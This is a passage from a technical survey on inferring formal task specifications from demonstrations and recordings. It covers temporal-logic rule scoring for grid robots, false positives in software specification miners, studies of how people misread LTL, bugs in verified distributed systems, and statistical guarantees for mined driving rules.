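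Bloem and colleagues combine a specification with a learned model. An engineer writes a pattern that locates the relevant part of the signal, such as the period after a disturbance. Software then measures features of that part, including its slope and dominant frequencies, and a model trained only on normal examples scores how unusual they are. Engineers can use the scores to decide which recordings to inspect first. However, the scores are harder to interpret than a threshold in metres or seconds, and an unusual signal may be harmless.

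## Inferring a robot's task rules from human demonstrations

A driver can know how to drive across a crossing without being able to state its rules. A demonstration is a trace produced by someone trying to do a task properly. It contains evidence that other recordings lack, because the person chose among alternatives to reach a goal. Suppose an operator steers a robot to a charging station in fourteen steps when a six-step route was open. If the operator wanted to get there, something was probably wrong with the short route. A miner that treats the recording only as a positive example can infer that the long route is allowed, but it can't infer anything about the short one.

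The task is therefore to find the rule that best explains the demonstrator's effort, given what was easy and hard to do. This requires a model of what else the demonstrator could have done.

### Rewards and rules

The established way to learn from demonstrations is to infer a numerical reward with inverse reinforcement learning. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) argues for inferring yes-or-no specifications instead. Its example is a robot on a grid that must reach a yellow recharging tile without touching red lava. If the robot steps on blue water, it must also step on a brown drying tile before it recharges.

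Rewards in this field usually depend only on the robot's current state, so they can't express the drying rule unless the state includes whether the robot is wet. An algorithm that has yet to infer the rule has no basis for including wetness in the state. It could include the robot's whole history instead, but the number of states would then grow exponentially with the length of the run.

Rewards are also hard to combine. Suppose a robot gets 10 points for recharging and loses 5 for touching lava, and each step of delay multiplies a gain or loss by 0.69. It can recharge in three steps by crossing a lava tile on the second, or in six steps by going round. The short route is worth 3.3 − 2.4 = 0.9 points and the long one 1.1, so the robot goes round. If a new wall lengthens the detour to nine steps, the long route is worth only 0.4 points, and the robot crosses the lava.

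Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues learned a reward from demonstrations, using the same factor of 0.69, and found the same fault. The robot avoided the lava and recharged on the original grid, but it entered the lava on a grid with one recharging tile removed. A different factor would have prevented this, but engineers would then have to tune by hand what the algorithm was supposed to learn.

With yes-or-no specifications, a run scores 1 if it satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise. If two rules are joined with "and", the robot scores 1 only if it obeys both, so a quick recharge can't make up for touching lava. This works well for safety rules as long as some route obeys both. If none does, every route scores 0, and the scores can't be used to pick the least harmful one. Engineers would then need to rank the rules, as researchers have proposed for traffic law. Yes-or-no rules also can't directly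 express goals such as "run as fast as possible".

### Comparing a demonstrator with random action

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues score a candidate rule by comparing p, the share of demonstrations that satisfy it, with q, the probability that a robot choosing its actions at random would satisfy it.

Apart from p, the method assumes as little as possible about the demonstrator, an approach known as the principle of maximum entropy. Among the traces that satisfy the rule, it assumes that the demonstrator produces each one in the same proportion as random action would. It assumes the same about the traces that violate the rule. A compliant trace is then p/q times as likely to come from the demonstrator as from random action, and a violating trace (1 − p)/(1 − q) times as likely. Multiplying these ratios for N demonstrations and taking the logarithm gives the score:

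N · [p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

If all the demonstrations comply, then p = 1, the second term drops out, and the score is N·ln(1/q). For ten demonstrations:

| Rule | Random action satisfies it | Demonstrations that comply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "True", which allows everything | always | 10 | 0 |
| An easy rule | 50% of the time | 10 | 10·ln 2 ≈ 6.9 |
| A hard rule | 1% of the time | 10 | 10·ln 100 ≈ 46 |
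| The same hard rule | 1% of the time | 9 | ≈ 38 |

A score of 6.9 means that the ten demonstrations are 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely if the demonstrator is following the rule as if they are acting at random. For a score of 46, the ratio is 10^20. The trivial formula "true", which any method that mines rules from positive examples must avoid returning, scores zero because random action always satisfies it. The method also tolerates mistakes. In the last row, one failure in ten demonstrations lowers the hard rule's score, but it is still far higher than the easy rule's.

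On its own, the formula gives a rule and its exact opposite the same score, because never satisfying a rule is as surprising as always satisfying its opposite. The researchers therefore exclude any rule that the demonstrators satisfied less often than random action would.

The other danger is memorisation. If random action would produce one of the ten recorded traces only once in a million attempts, the rule "do one of these ten things" scores 138 and beats every rule in the table. When the same demonstrations satisfy two rules, the stricter rule scores at least as well. The result therefore depends heavily on which candidate rules the engineers allow.

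In the experiment, the robot already knew that it had to recharge and avoid lava, and an operator gave five demonstrations to teach it the drying rule. A small grammar generated 930 candidate rules. Because stricter rules score better, the algorithm could skip many of the looser ones, and it calculated q for only 172 candidates. After about 95 seconds it returned

H((recharging ∧ P water) → (¬water S drying)).

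These operators refer to the past. H means "at every step so far", P means "now or earlier", and S means "since". The formula therefore means that whenever the robot recharges after being in water, it must have visited a drying tile and stayed out of the water since then. This is exactly the intended rule, and the robot can combine it with the two rules it already had.

### Demonstrators with bad luck

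The score depends only on whether each demonstration complied, so it is unfair to a demonstrator who had bad luck. For example, an operator might steer towards the recharging tile and away from the lava, but a gust of wind might push the robot into it. Anyone watching could still tell what the operator was trying to do.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, tested the earlier model on one such failed attempt. The model rated the actual task as less likely than "true", the rule that allows everything. It too optimistically assumes that demonstrators choose their actions knowing when the wind will blow. The model suits settings without chance, or demonstrators who fix all their actions in advance.

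The new version judges each choice by what the demonstrator could have known at the time. It works backwards from the end of the run:

- A finished run is worth θ if it satisfies the rule and 0 if it doesn't.
- Where chance decides what happens next, the value is the average over the possible outcomes.
- Where the demonstrator decides, the probability of choosing an action is proportional to e raised to the power of that action's value.

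The number θ describes how consistently the demonstrator picks good actions. The algorithm adjusts θ until the imaginary demonstrator satisfies the rule as often as the real one did.

Suppose θ = 5 and only one choice remains, between an action that succeeds 90% of the time and one that succeeds 20%. Their values are 4.5 and 1, so someone following the rule picks the better action about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for someone choosing at random. Choosing the better action is therefore evidence that the person is following the rule, even if the attempt fails.

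On the failed attempt, the new version rated the true task more than three times as likely as any of the alternatives. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia also ran a larger test, in which the robot slipped to the left on one move in 32. They gave the algorithm six demonstrations without saying which had succeeded. In one of them, the robot kept slipping and ran out of time before it could dry off. The scores are again logarithms relative to "true":

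| Candidate rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava, and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| "True" | 0 |
| Recharge, and avoid lava | 4 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Recharge, and don't recharge while wet | 15 |
| All three | 27 |

The full task scored 12 higher than the next-best candidate, which means the demonstrations are about 160,000 times as likely under the full task. The table also shows why an algorithm shouldn't judge rules one at a time. "Avoid lava" has the worst score on its own, presumably because someone who wanted only to avoid lava would have kept further away from it, but adding it to the other two rules raises the score from 15 to 27. A search that discarded every rule with a negative score would have lost part of the task.

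The test compared only eight candidates, all written by the researchers. They left open how to choose candidates and what probability to assign each one before seeing any demonstrations. They consider choosing these probabilities well essential for avoiding overfitting.

### Searching without a list of candidates

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, dealt with the choice of candidates by searching among automata, which they don't have to list in advance. Their algorithm turns demonstrations into the labelled examples that miners of event logs use. It repeats three steps:

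1. Propose a small automaton that fits the labelled examples so far. At the start there are none.
2. Calculate how surprising the demonstrations would be if this automaton were the true task. Find another path that would make them less surprising if its label changed from acceptable to unacceptable, or the reverse.
3. Add that path to the examples with its new label.

In one demonstration, the robot slips into water and then detours to a drying tile. If the task were only to recharge and avoid lava, the detour would be surprising, because a shorter path leads straight to the recharging tile. The algorithm therefore labels the shorter path unacceptable. The next automaton must exclude that path, and one simple way is to require drying. To guard against memorisation, the search minimises the size of the automaton plus the surprise of the demonstrations.

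When the algorithm started with the rules that the robot must recharge and avoid lava, it needed fewer than six rounds to find a likely automaton from one unfinished demonstration. When it had to learn the whole task from two complete demonstrations, it also inferred that touching lava means failure. This took about nine minutes, mostly spent calculating how someone would act under each new automaton. In both cases, the search found likelier automata than trying them in order of size did.

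The automata still differed from the true one, mainly in what they allowed after the robot had visited a recharging tile. On this small grid and with short runs, these differences had almost no effect on behaviour, so the demonstrations couldn't resolve them. The researchers also simplified the problem by dropping blank tiles from the examples and treating several steps on the same colour as one.

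### Inefficient people and faulty recordings

People also make mistakes that aren't due to chance, and a common one is inefficiency. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) briefly describes work by Chou, Ozay and Berenson that allows for demonstrators who obey the rule but take a longer path than necessary. This makes a detour weaker evidence of a rule. If a demonstrator takes fourteen steps when six would do, the short route is probably forbidden, but if thirteen would do, the extra step may mean nothing. An algorithm that assumed perfect efficiency would infer a spurious rule to explain that step.

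Other demonstrators know what to do but can't do it well. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, mention people who operate a robot arm remotely and spill liquid while pouring, or overshoot a hole when inserting a peg. Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021), in *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, handle uneven quality, but their method needs the user to write some of the requirements in STL first. It uses robustness to rank the demonstrations and gives better ones more influence on the reward that the robot learns. A demonstration that breaks a safety requirement is still useful, because the method penalises the states where the violation occurred and ignores the rest of the run.

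Fahim and colleagues consider a different problem, in which the demonstrator did everything right but a faulty sensor recorded something else. Their method assumes that each trace contains at most a known number of errors, and lists everything that could have happened. If a two-step trace records two yes-or-no facts per step and may contain one error, there are five possibilities: the trace as recorded, and four versions with one fact changed. The learned formula must fit at least one possibility for each trace, except for a small share of traces it may get wrong.

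They tested it on artificial traces from a heating and cooling system, already labelled as good or bad. The true rule was that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on at the next step:

G((hot ∧ occupied) → X cooling).

In three of four tests, the method instead returned G(cooling → occupied), which means the air conditioning is on only when someone is in the room. This reverses the rule's direction and ignores the temperature. An air conditioner that never switches on would satisfy it. Across these tests and six others with different rules, none of the ten formulas was equivalent to the true one, though most contained part of it. An earlier method that allows for wrong labels but not wrong recordings did worse, often returning formulas such as "hot at the next step". Corrupted recordings still seem to be a serious obstacle, even in very small problems.

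### From demonstrations to a robot that reacts

Once an algorithm has inferred a rule, the robot still has to carry it out among things that move. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does both.

Like the miner that Ammons and colleagues built for event logs, the system learns an automaton by merging similar states, and gives each transition a probability based on how often the demonstrators used it. The researchers interpret frequent choices as preferences, so a rare clumsy demonstration does limited harm.

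Merging states too eagerly can make the automaton allow dangerous behaviour. To prevent this, engineers write safety rules in temporal logic, and the system merges two states only if they have the same status under those rules. If no demonstration broke a safety rule, the finished automaton can't allow a trace that breaks one. The researchers also tried removing unsafe behaviour after learning, which was just as safe but distorted the preferences and produced larger automata.

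The last stage treats the task as a game in which the surroundings do whatever is worst for the robot. The system looks for strategies that still complete the task and calculates the best trade-offs between the cost of the robot's actions and the demonstrators' preferences.

| Task | Demonstrations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Visit a shipwreck and a school of fish in either order, avoiding coral | 1,000, generated from the true automaton | Learned the right structure, with probabilities within 0.02 of the true ones. With fish that moved at random, the robot succeeded in all 1,000 simulated runs |
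| Recharge, but dry off first if wet | 5, from the experiment by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues | Learned an automaton in under 0.01 seconds, including the drying rule |
| Build an arch from three blocks with a robot arm | 9, of which five were fast, three slower and one very slow | Learned the fast method and built the arch |
| Pour three liquors, the third one last, while a person borrows bottles | 3 | Kept to the order, and poured another liquor or waited when a bottle was missing |

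On the second task, this approach was much faster than testing 930 formulas. But the automaton also wrongly required the robot to recharge immediately after leaving the drying tile, because every demonstration that included drying happened to end that way.

The result also depended on a setting that controls how readily the system merges. At a higher value, the automaton lost the drying rule and required only that the robot reach a recharging tile. The researchers fixed this by adding a safety formula, but that formula prohibited entering lava and recharging while wet, which was most of what the demonstrations were supposed to teach. In the liquor task, they likewise supplied the rule that the third liquor comes last, so the demonstrations contributed mainly the goal and the preferred order of the other two. These results are better evidence that a robot can learn preferences within known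 safety rules than that it can learn the safety rules.

The strategies' guarantees depend on assumptions about people. The liquor task assumes that a person never borrows the same bottle twice, never takes one the robot is holding, and returns a borrowed bottle within two of the robot's actions. The guarantees don't cover a person who walks off with a bottle. In a variation on the recharging task, the robot represents a car and another moving figure represents a pedestrian. The car reaches its goal without a collision whatever the pedestrian does, but the pedestrian can walk only in the top two rows of the grid. This restriction is an environment model E of the same kind as the two-cell assumption at the crossing, and the demonstrations provide no evidence for it.

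The game also grows quickly. With two figures for the robot to chase, it had about 1.4 million possible moves, and finding the best trade-offs took 27 minutes on a laptop.

### What engineers must supply beforehand

All of these methods need a vocabulary, the list of basic facts that a rule may mention. As with the hand-chosen features in models of pedestrians, an algorithm can't learn that something matters if the list omits it. On the grid, the vocabulary is a few tile colours. On a street, it might need to include "a person is walking towards the kerb" and "patrol cars are holding back traffic", and the robot would need software that can recognise both.

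The scoring methods also need a model of the dynamics, which gives the probability of each action's possible outcomes. Errors in this model distort the scores. If the modelled chance of random action satisfying a rule is 1% but the true chance is 50%, ten compliant demonstrations score 46 instead of 6.9, so compliance that could easily be coincidence looks like strong evidence for the rule.

Driving would cause another problem for the simplest version of the score. A car that steered at random would usually leave the road before it got close to another vehicle, so it would satisfy "never follow too closely" most of the time. A careful driver would therefore get little credit for obeying that rule. It might be fairer to compare the careful driver with one who stays on the road but is otherwise careless, though somebody would then have to model the careless driver.

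Demonstrations also can't reveal a safety rule that the demonstrator had no occasion to follow, as Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues acknowledge in their 2021 study. If the grid contains no lava, demonstrations on it can't show that the robot must avoid lava. Random action then avoids lava 100% of the time, so even a thousand perfect demonstrations score 0 under the scoring rule. If there is lava in a far corner and random action avoids it 95% of the time, ten demonstrations score only 0.5. The evidence is strong when the demonstrator had to make an effort to avoid the danger.

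For some rules it is easier to write a sentence than to stage enough dangerous situations. Innes and Ramamoorthy give the example of not moving a robot's hand above a certain speed near a fragile object. Demonstrations might take a very long time to bring this out, since a slow movement near a vase could have many explanations. In their system, a user first shows the robot how to pour from a cup and then adds "don't tip the cup until you are close to the bowl", roughly

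¬tipped U near bowl.

The robot then learns a movement that stays close to the demonstration while satisfying the formula. During training, the system searches for slightly different starting positions from which the robot would break the rule, and corrects the movement for those.

The same choice arises for a self-driving car. A thousand hours of careful driving on roads without roadworks provide no evidence of how to treat a row of cones. Engineers would have to either write the rule themselves or record drivers passing closed lanes, preferably when the closed lane was empty and the open one was slow.

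## How far an inferred specification can be trusted

Even recordings that included plenty of roadworks would only show what drivers did, whereas verification needs a statement of what the car ought to do. The gap matters most when engineers mine the rules from the same system that they want to check. Suppose they had recorded a fleet whose cars slow to 5 mph for a school bus and then drive on, as a Waymo did in 2025. A miner that treats every recording as a positive example could return

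G(stop arm out → speed ≤ 5 mph).

The cars obey this rule, so a verifier would pass them, and the fault would now be part of the specification.

This objection is weaker against miners that tolerate exceptions. The X11 miner found two bugs because most of the programs didn't have them. But a fault doesn't stand out if every trace shares it, which can happen with a fleet of cars because they usually all run the same software.

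One reply is to mine rules from many sources. Programs by different companies are unlikely to contain the same mistake, so a rule that holds across all of them has better support than a rule from one. This doesn't help with bad habits that most people share, such as following too closely on the motorway.

Engineers can also treat the mined rule as a draft for a person to approve, as with the "de facto" specifications of car engines. The person then supplies the missing judgement, if they understand the formula.

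Inferred rules have a more modest use in detecting change. Engineers infer rules from the current software and check the next version against them. If the old version always braked within 0.5 seconds of detecting a pedestrian and the new one sometimes takes 0.8, they learn that the behaviour has changed without having to assume that 0.5 seconds was right. But this check misses faults present in both versions, and it can flag the repair of a fault.

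### How mined rules go wrong

Some mined rules are coincidences, like the rule in FrozenLake that the player must never move upwards. Coincidences are hard to avoid because there are so many possible rules. A program that calls 1,000 different functions has almost a million possible rules of the form "b must follow a", and some will fit the recordings by accident.

More data helps rule out coincidences, but it also adds evidence for habits that aren't rules. If nearly every driver leaving a factory turns right because the town is on that side, a million recordings will support "always turn right" better than a thousand would. The drivers have no duty to turn right, but nothing in the recordings distinguishes this habit from their duty to stop at a red light.

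When a rare danger is absent from the recordings, the miner misses the rule for it and may also infer a rule that forbids the right response. From recordings without ambulances, it could infer that cars never drive onto the verge, even though they should when an ambulance needs the space.

A missing term in the vocabulary can also distort a rule. Careful drivers brake when someone walks towards the kerb. If the recordings include braking and stepping out but not walking towards the kerb, the drivers seem to brake just before anyone steps out. The miner may then return a rule that the car can follow only if it knows in advance when someone will step out.

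### False positives in software rules

Le Goues and Weimer, in *Specification Mining With Few False Positives*, report that 90–99% of the rules proposed by earlier software specification miners were false positives, meaning they were not real rules of the program. They studied rules of the form "b must follow a", such as closing a file after opening it.

A miner called ECC, by Engler and colleagues, counts how often function b follows function a and how often a occurs without b, then ranks the pairs by how unlikely the pattern is to be accidental. On a million lines of Java, only 13 of its 2,808 candidates were real. A later miner, WN, relied on the fact that programmers often make mistakes in error-handling code, and considered only pairs of functions from the same library. On the same code, 69 of its 649 candidates were real.

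Le Goues and Weimer thought these miners were wrong to trust all code equally. They compare the task to learning English grammar from school essays, where it makes sense to rely on the students who passed. To estimate how trustworthy each piece of code is, their miner considers factors such as how often programmers have changed it, whether they copied it from elsewhere, how readable it is and how often a typical run would execute it. Copying matters because copies of the same fragment are not independent evidence.

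They weighted these signals with linear regression, trained on rules that people had already labelled as real or false. Frequently run code turned out to be the best guide. To their surprise, it made no significant difference whether the last person to edit the code was a frequent contributor.

They tested two versions on seven Java programs with 866,000 lines in total. One balanced finding real rules against avoiding false ones, and the other only tried to avoid false ones:

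| Miner | Real rules | False rules | Share false | Violations of the real rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECC | 13 | 2,508 | 99% | 50 |
| WN | 68 | 567 | 89% | 426 |
| New miner, balanced | 49 | 107 | 69% | 740 |
| New miner, strict | 20 | 1 | 5% | 265 |

With the strict version, an engineer inspects 21 candidates instead of WN's 635, but gets fewer than a third as many real rules. The violations are methods that break a real rule, and they occur in the same programs the miner learned from. The miner could find these faults because most of that code was correct.

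Le Goues and Weimer decided for themselves which rules were real, by reading the code, and all the rules had the same simple form. Their 5% figure is therefore a poor guide to what to expect for a following distance or a robot's task.

Later studies, such as those of Bolt and the railway gate controller, have mostly measured how well a formula fits or classifies traces. A formula can fit and classify traces well and still be the wrong rule. Fahim and colleagues compared mined formulas with the true rules and got poor results. Fan and Kong list noise, uncertainty and a shortage of labelled data among the open problems in mining STL.

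### Checks that a computer can run

Before anyone spends time on a mined formula, software can test it for some common defects:

| Check | What it detects | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | Rules that no trace can satisfy | "Never enter the left lane, and at some point overtake in the left lane" |
| Vacuity | A rule that holds only because its condition never arises | "Stop for school buses", checked on recordings from the school holidays |
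| Realisability | A rule that no car can guarantee to follow, whatever others do | "Brake exactly one second before a pedestrian steps out" |
| Coverage | Behaviour that the rules leave open | Every rule still holds after an engineer disables the headlights |

To check satisfiability, a tool turns the formula into an automaton and searches for a run that the automaton accepts, much as a model checker does. A rule mined from positive examples usually passes, because the examples satisfy it. The check is more useful when engineers combine mined rules with written ones, because the combined rules may contradict each other. If the same search on the negated formula finds no run, the rule is true of every trace and so excludes nothing.

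A vacuity check replaces part of the formula with something stronger and tests it again. In G(school bus → stopped), the tool can replace "stopped" with "false". The new formula means there is never a school bus. If the recordings also satisfy the new formula, they contain no evidence about stopping. This check would have flagged most of the vehicles that "obeyed" the stop-sign rule at the German junctions.

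A realisability check treats driving as a game between the car and its surroundings. The car has to act at each step without knowing what others will do next, and the tool looks for a strategy that always satisfies the rule. The rule about braking before somebody steps out fails this check, even though the careful drivers' recordings satisfy it. Engineers can learn from such a failure that a term is missing, in this case "walking towards the kerb".

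To check how much the rules cover, the tool changes the system model and checks the rules again. Using a model in which the vehicle stays parked, it could reveal that the crossing rule lacks a liveness requirement, meaning that the rule never requires the vehicle to move.

These checks do not replace validation, because a wrong specification can pass them. For example, a speed limit of 200 km/h for residential streets is satisfiable and realisable, and ordinary driving satisfies it non-vacuously.

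### Approving a formula by reading it

Researchers often describe mined formulas as interpretable, which suggests that a person can read one and decide whether it is right. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such a claim about temporal logic, and none had tested it on anyone except its own authors.

They then ran an experiment with 62 people, some of whom knew formal methods. Participants saw the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a grid and an STL formula that limited how the blue team could move. They chose one of three answers: every plan that fits the formula wins, no plan fits it, or some plan that fits it loses. This task resembles approving a specification, which requires considering everything the formula allows.

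On average, participants got 45% of their 30 cases right. Half of the formulas were valid, so someone who approved every formula without reading it would have scored about 50%.

The mistakes also tended to be dangerous, because participants usually recognised valid formulas but were wrong more often than right about formulas that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people found one winning plan and stopped looking. The 13 participants most familiar with formal methods were just as confident when wrong as when right, although familiarity went with slightly higher scores. Presenting the formula as indented English or as a decision tree made no significant difference, though people preferred the English.

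Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tested whether people do better when they have to work through examples. Their 55 participants played a similar game in which they judged formulas valid or invalid. Two groups had to draw three winning routes before calling a formula valid, or one losing route before calling it invalid. For one of these groups, software rejected any route that broke the formula.

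| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Drew routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |
| Drew routes, without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Only read the formula | 62% | 20 minutes |

Guessing would give 50%, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. In the group without feedback, about a third of the routes broke the formula they were supposed to illustrate. One participant had a better strategy of imagining a robot that wanted to be caught and asking whether the formula would stop it. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could help by generating edge cases, such as traces that only just satisfy the formula.

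Both experiments used an artificial game, and many participants had never seen temporal logic, so engineers who know their own system might do better. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) also provides some contrary evidence. People without training in logic used an interactive tool to form and interpret queries about an agent's behaviour, and did significantly better than the 25% expected from guessing. But recognising what a query describes is easier than finding the one bad plan that a specification permits.

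### Common misreadings of LTL

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, began their research after a talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL and nobody in the audience spotted it, even though some of them knew the logic. They asked students and researchers to translate short formulas into English, and English sentences into formulas. In a later study, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, gave similar questions to other students and to people at a research symposium on LTL for traces that end. The questions varied, so the percentages are only roughly comparable:

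| Participants | Formulas misread | Formulas written wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students on a logic course | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used or studied LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |
| 24 people from the symposium | 20% | 34% |
| 31 engineering students, before a lecture on LTL | 48% | 66% |
| 24 students on the same course, after the lecture | 39% | 63% |

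These formulas were much shorter than those in the capture-the-flag game. Reading formulas was easier than writing them, which is somewhat encouraging for mining, because the miner generates the formulas and people only have to read them. Even so, the researchers misread about one formula in six.

*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) presents an online tutor built around these mistakes. By April 2025, about 254 people had used it, and 23% of their 2,261 answers were wrong. The most common misconception was assuming an "always" that isn't in the formula, such as reading G(x → y) to mean that once x occurs, y must stay true forever.

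This misreading could be serious for the rule about police officers, G(stop signal → stopped). A reader who supplies the extra "always" will think the car must stay stopped after a van hides the officer, and so will approve a formula that lets the car drive off.

Another common mistake concerns "until". The formula *x* U *y* requires *y* to happen eventually, but half of the logic students thought *x* could continue forever. The improved rule for the officer used *stopped* U *go signal*. If the officer leaves without waving the car on, the car violates this formula even if it waits forever. A reader with the misconception would miss this problem, but a realisability check would find it, because the car cannot control whether the officer gives the signal.

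Language models make some of the same mistakes as people. Ye and colleagues describe a case in which their own model moved an "if … then" outside the "always" it belonged in. A person who checks a model's draft may therefore miss an error they could have made themselves.

### Judging examples instead

People are better at judging a single trace than at writing a formula. At the symposium, 8% of answers were wrong when people had to say whether a given trace satisfied a formula, compared with 34% when they had to write a formula. People who judge traces by what they want, without seeing the formula, don't need to know the logic.

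*Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool called PICK. A language model proposes several formulas for an English sentence, and PICK adds variants that contain typical human errors. PICK then looks for traces that one candidate formula accepts and another rejects, and asks the user whether each trace is acceptable.

One of their examples is "the red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first". With r for "the red light is on", two candidates are

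r ∧ F G ¬r and ¬r U (r ∧ X G ¬r).

The formula on the left is wrong because it requires the light to be on at the start and allows it to stay on for several steps. PICK could show a trace in which the light is on for two steps and then off forever. When the user rejects this trace, PICK counts the rejection against the formula on the left. If no candidate survives, PICK reports this instead of returning the least bad one.

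In a test, people with essentially no knowledge of LTL chose among three to nine candidate formulas at a time by classifying traces. The median number of classifications was between 8 and 13. In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026) give another reason to keep people involved: the user's own request may have been unclear.

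The same approach would suit mined rules, since a miner often finds several formulas that fit, as with the requests and grants. But the user still has to know the answer. An engineer who has never thought about what a car should do when a police officer disappears won't learn it from the trace.

### Errors in written specifications

Hand-written specifications contain errors too, so it would be unfair to compare mined rules with a perfect standard. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Such systems keep copies of data on several computers and have to cope with crashes and lost messages. The researchers read the code and specifications and tested the programs with faulty networks and file systems. They found 16 bugs:

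| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not guarantee that the system carries out each request exactly once, so a duplicated message could cause a repeat |
| Verification tools | 3 | Under certain conditions, the tools could accept an incorrect program |
| Layer connecting verified code to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi assumed that a client's whole request would arrive in one piece, and its server could crash when it didn't |
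| Verified protocols | 0 | – |

The researchers searched for more than eight months and specifically looked for protocol errors, which are common in unverified systems. The proofs seem to have prevented these errors. Most of the failures came from wrong assumptions about the systems' surroundings, which the environment model E is meant to describe. Chapar, for example, depended on a reliable network but sent its updates by a method that can lose or duplicate them.

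A log from a busy network would probably have contained lost and duplicated messages, and a monitor for the assumption "every message arrives exactly once" would have reported them. Engineers can use recordings to test written assumptions as well as to propose new ones. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that mainly tests the boundary between verified and unverified code, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

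The three systems were research prototypes, so the proportions may differ in commercial software. Still, the experts who wrote these specifications knew exactly what they wanted to prove, which is rarely true of people specifying how a car should behave around pedestrians.

### Statistical guarantees

Some methods attach a probability to a mined rule. Fan and Kong's survey includes one from 2024 by Soroka, Sinha and Lall, who learn temporal logic formulas "with statistical guarantees". Conformal prediction is a standard way to get such a guarantee, and the following distance can illustrate how it works.

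Engineers set aside 99 drives that the miner has not seen and sort them by their smallest gap. If the next drive comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so its smallest gap has a 5 in 100 chance of being below the fifth smallest of the 99. If the engineers set c to that fifth-smallest gap, the next drive has at least a 95% chance of satisfying G(gap ≥ c). They don't need to know how gaps are distributed.

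With only four drivers, the guarantee is weak. If c is the tailgater's 9 metres, a fifth driver has up to a one-in-five chance of coming closer.

A simpler calculation applies when the rule is fixed and engineers test it on N new drives. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing no violations is (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.1% and N = 3,000, this is about 5%. After 3,000 drives without a violation, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. For a fleet with half a million rides a week, a rate just below that limit would mean almost 500 violations a week. To lower the limit to one in a million, engineers would need about three million drives without a violation.

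Both calculations assume that future drives resemble the recorded ones. This may not hold with new software, in another city, in a snowy winter, or once pedestrians are used to driverless cars and behave differently. A hundred drives by one person are also weak evidence of how other people drive.

The test drives must play no part in choosing the rule. Suppose a miner has 1,000 candidate rules, each violated on 3% of drives in general, and checks them all on the same 100 drives. Each rule has about a 5% chance of passing with no violations, so if the rules behave independently, around 48 will pass. Engineers can correct for this, but only by using more data or accepting a weaker guarantee.

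The probability also doesn't measure whether the rule is a good one. Even if 95% of drivers keep at least 14 metres from the car in front, 14 metres may be too short to stop in. And a guarantee about drives as a whole can hold even if the car fails in one particular situation. If one drive in 1,000 includes a closed lane and the car enters it every time, the car still obeys the rule on 99.9% of its drives. To discover the problem, engineers would have to realise that closed lanes matter and count the drives past them separately.
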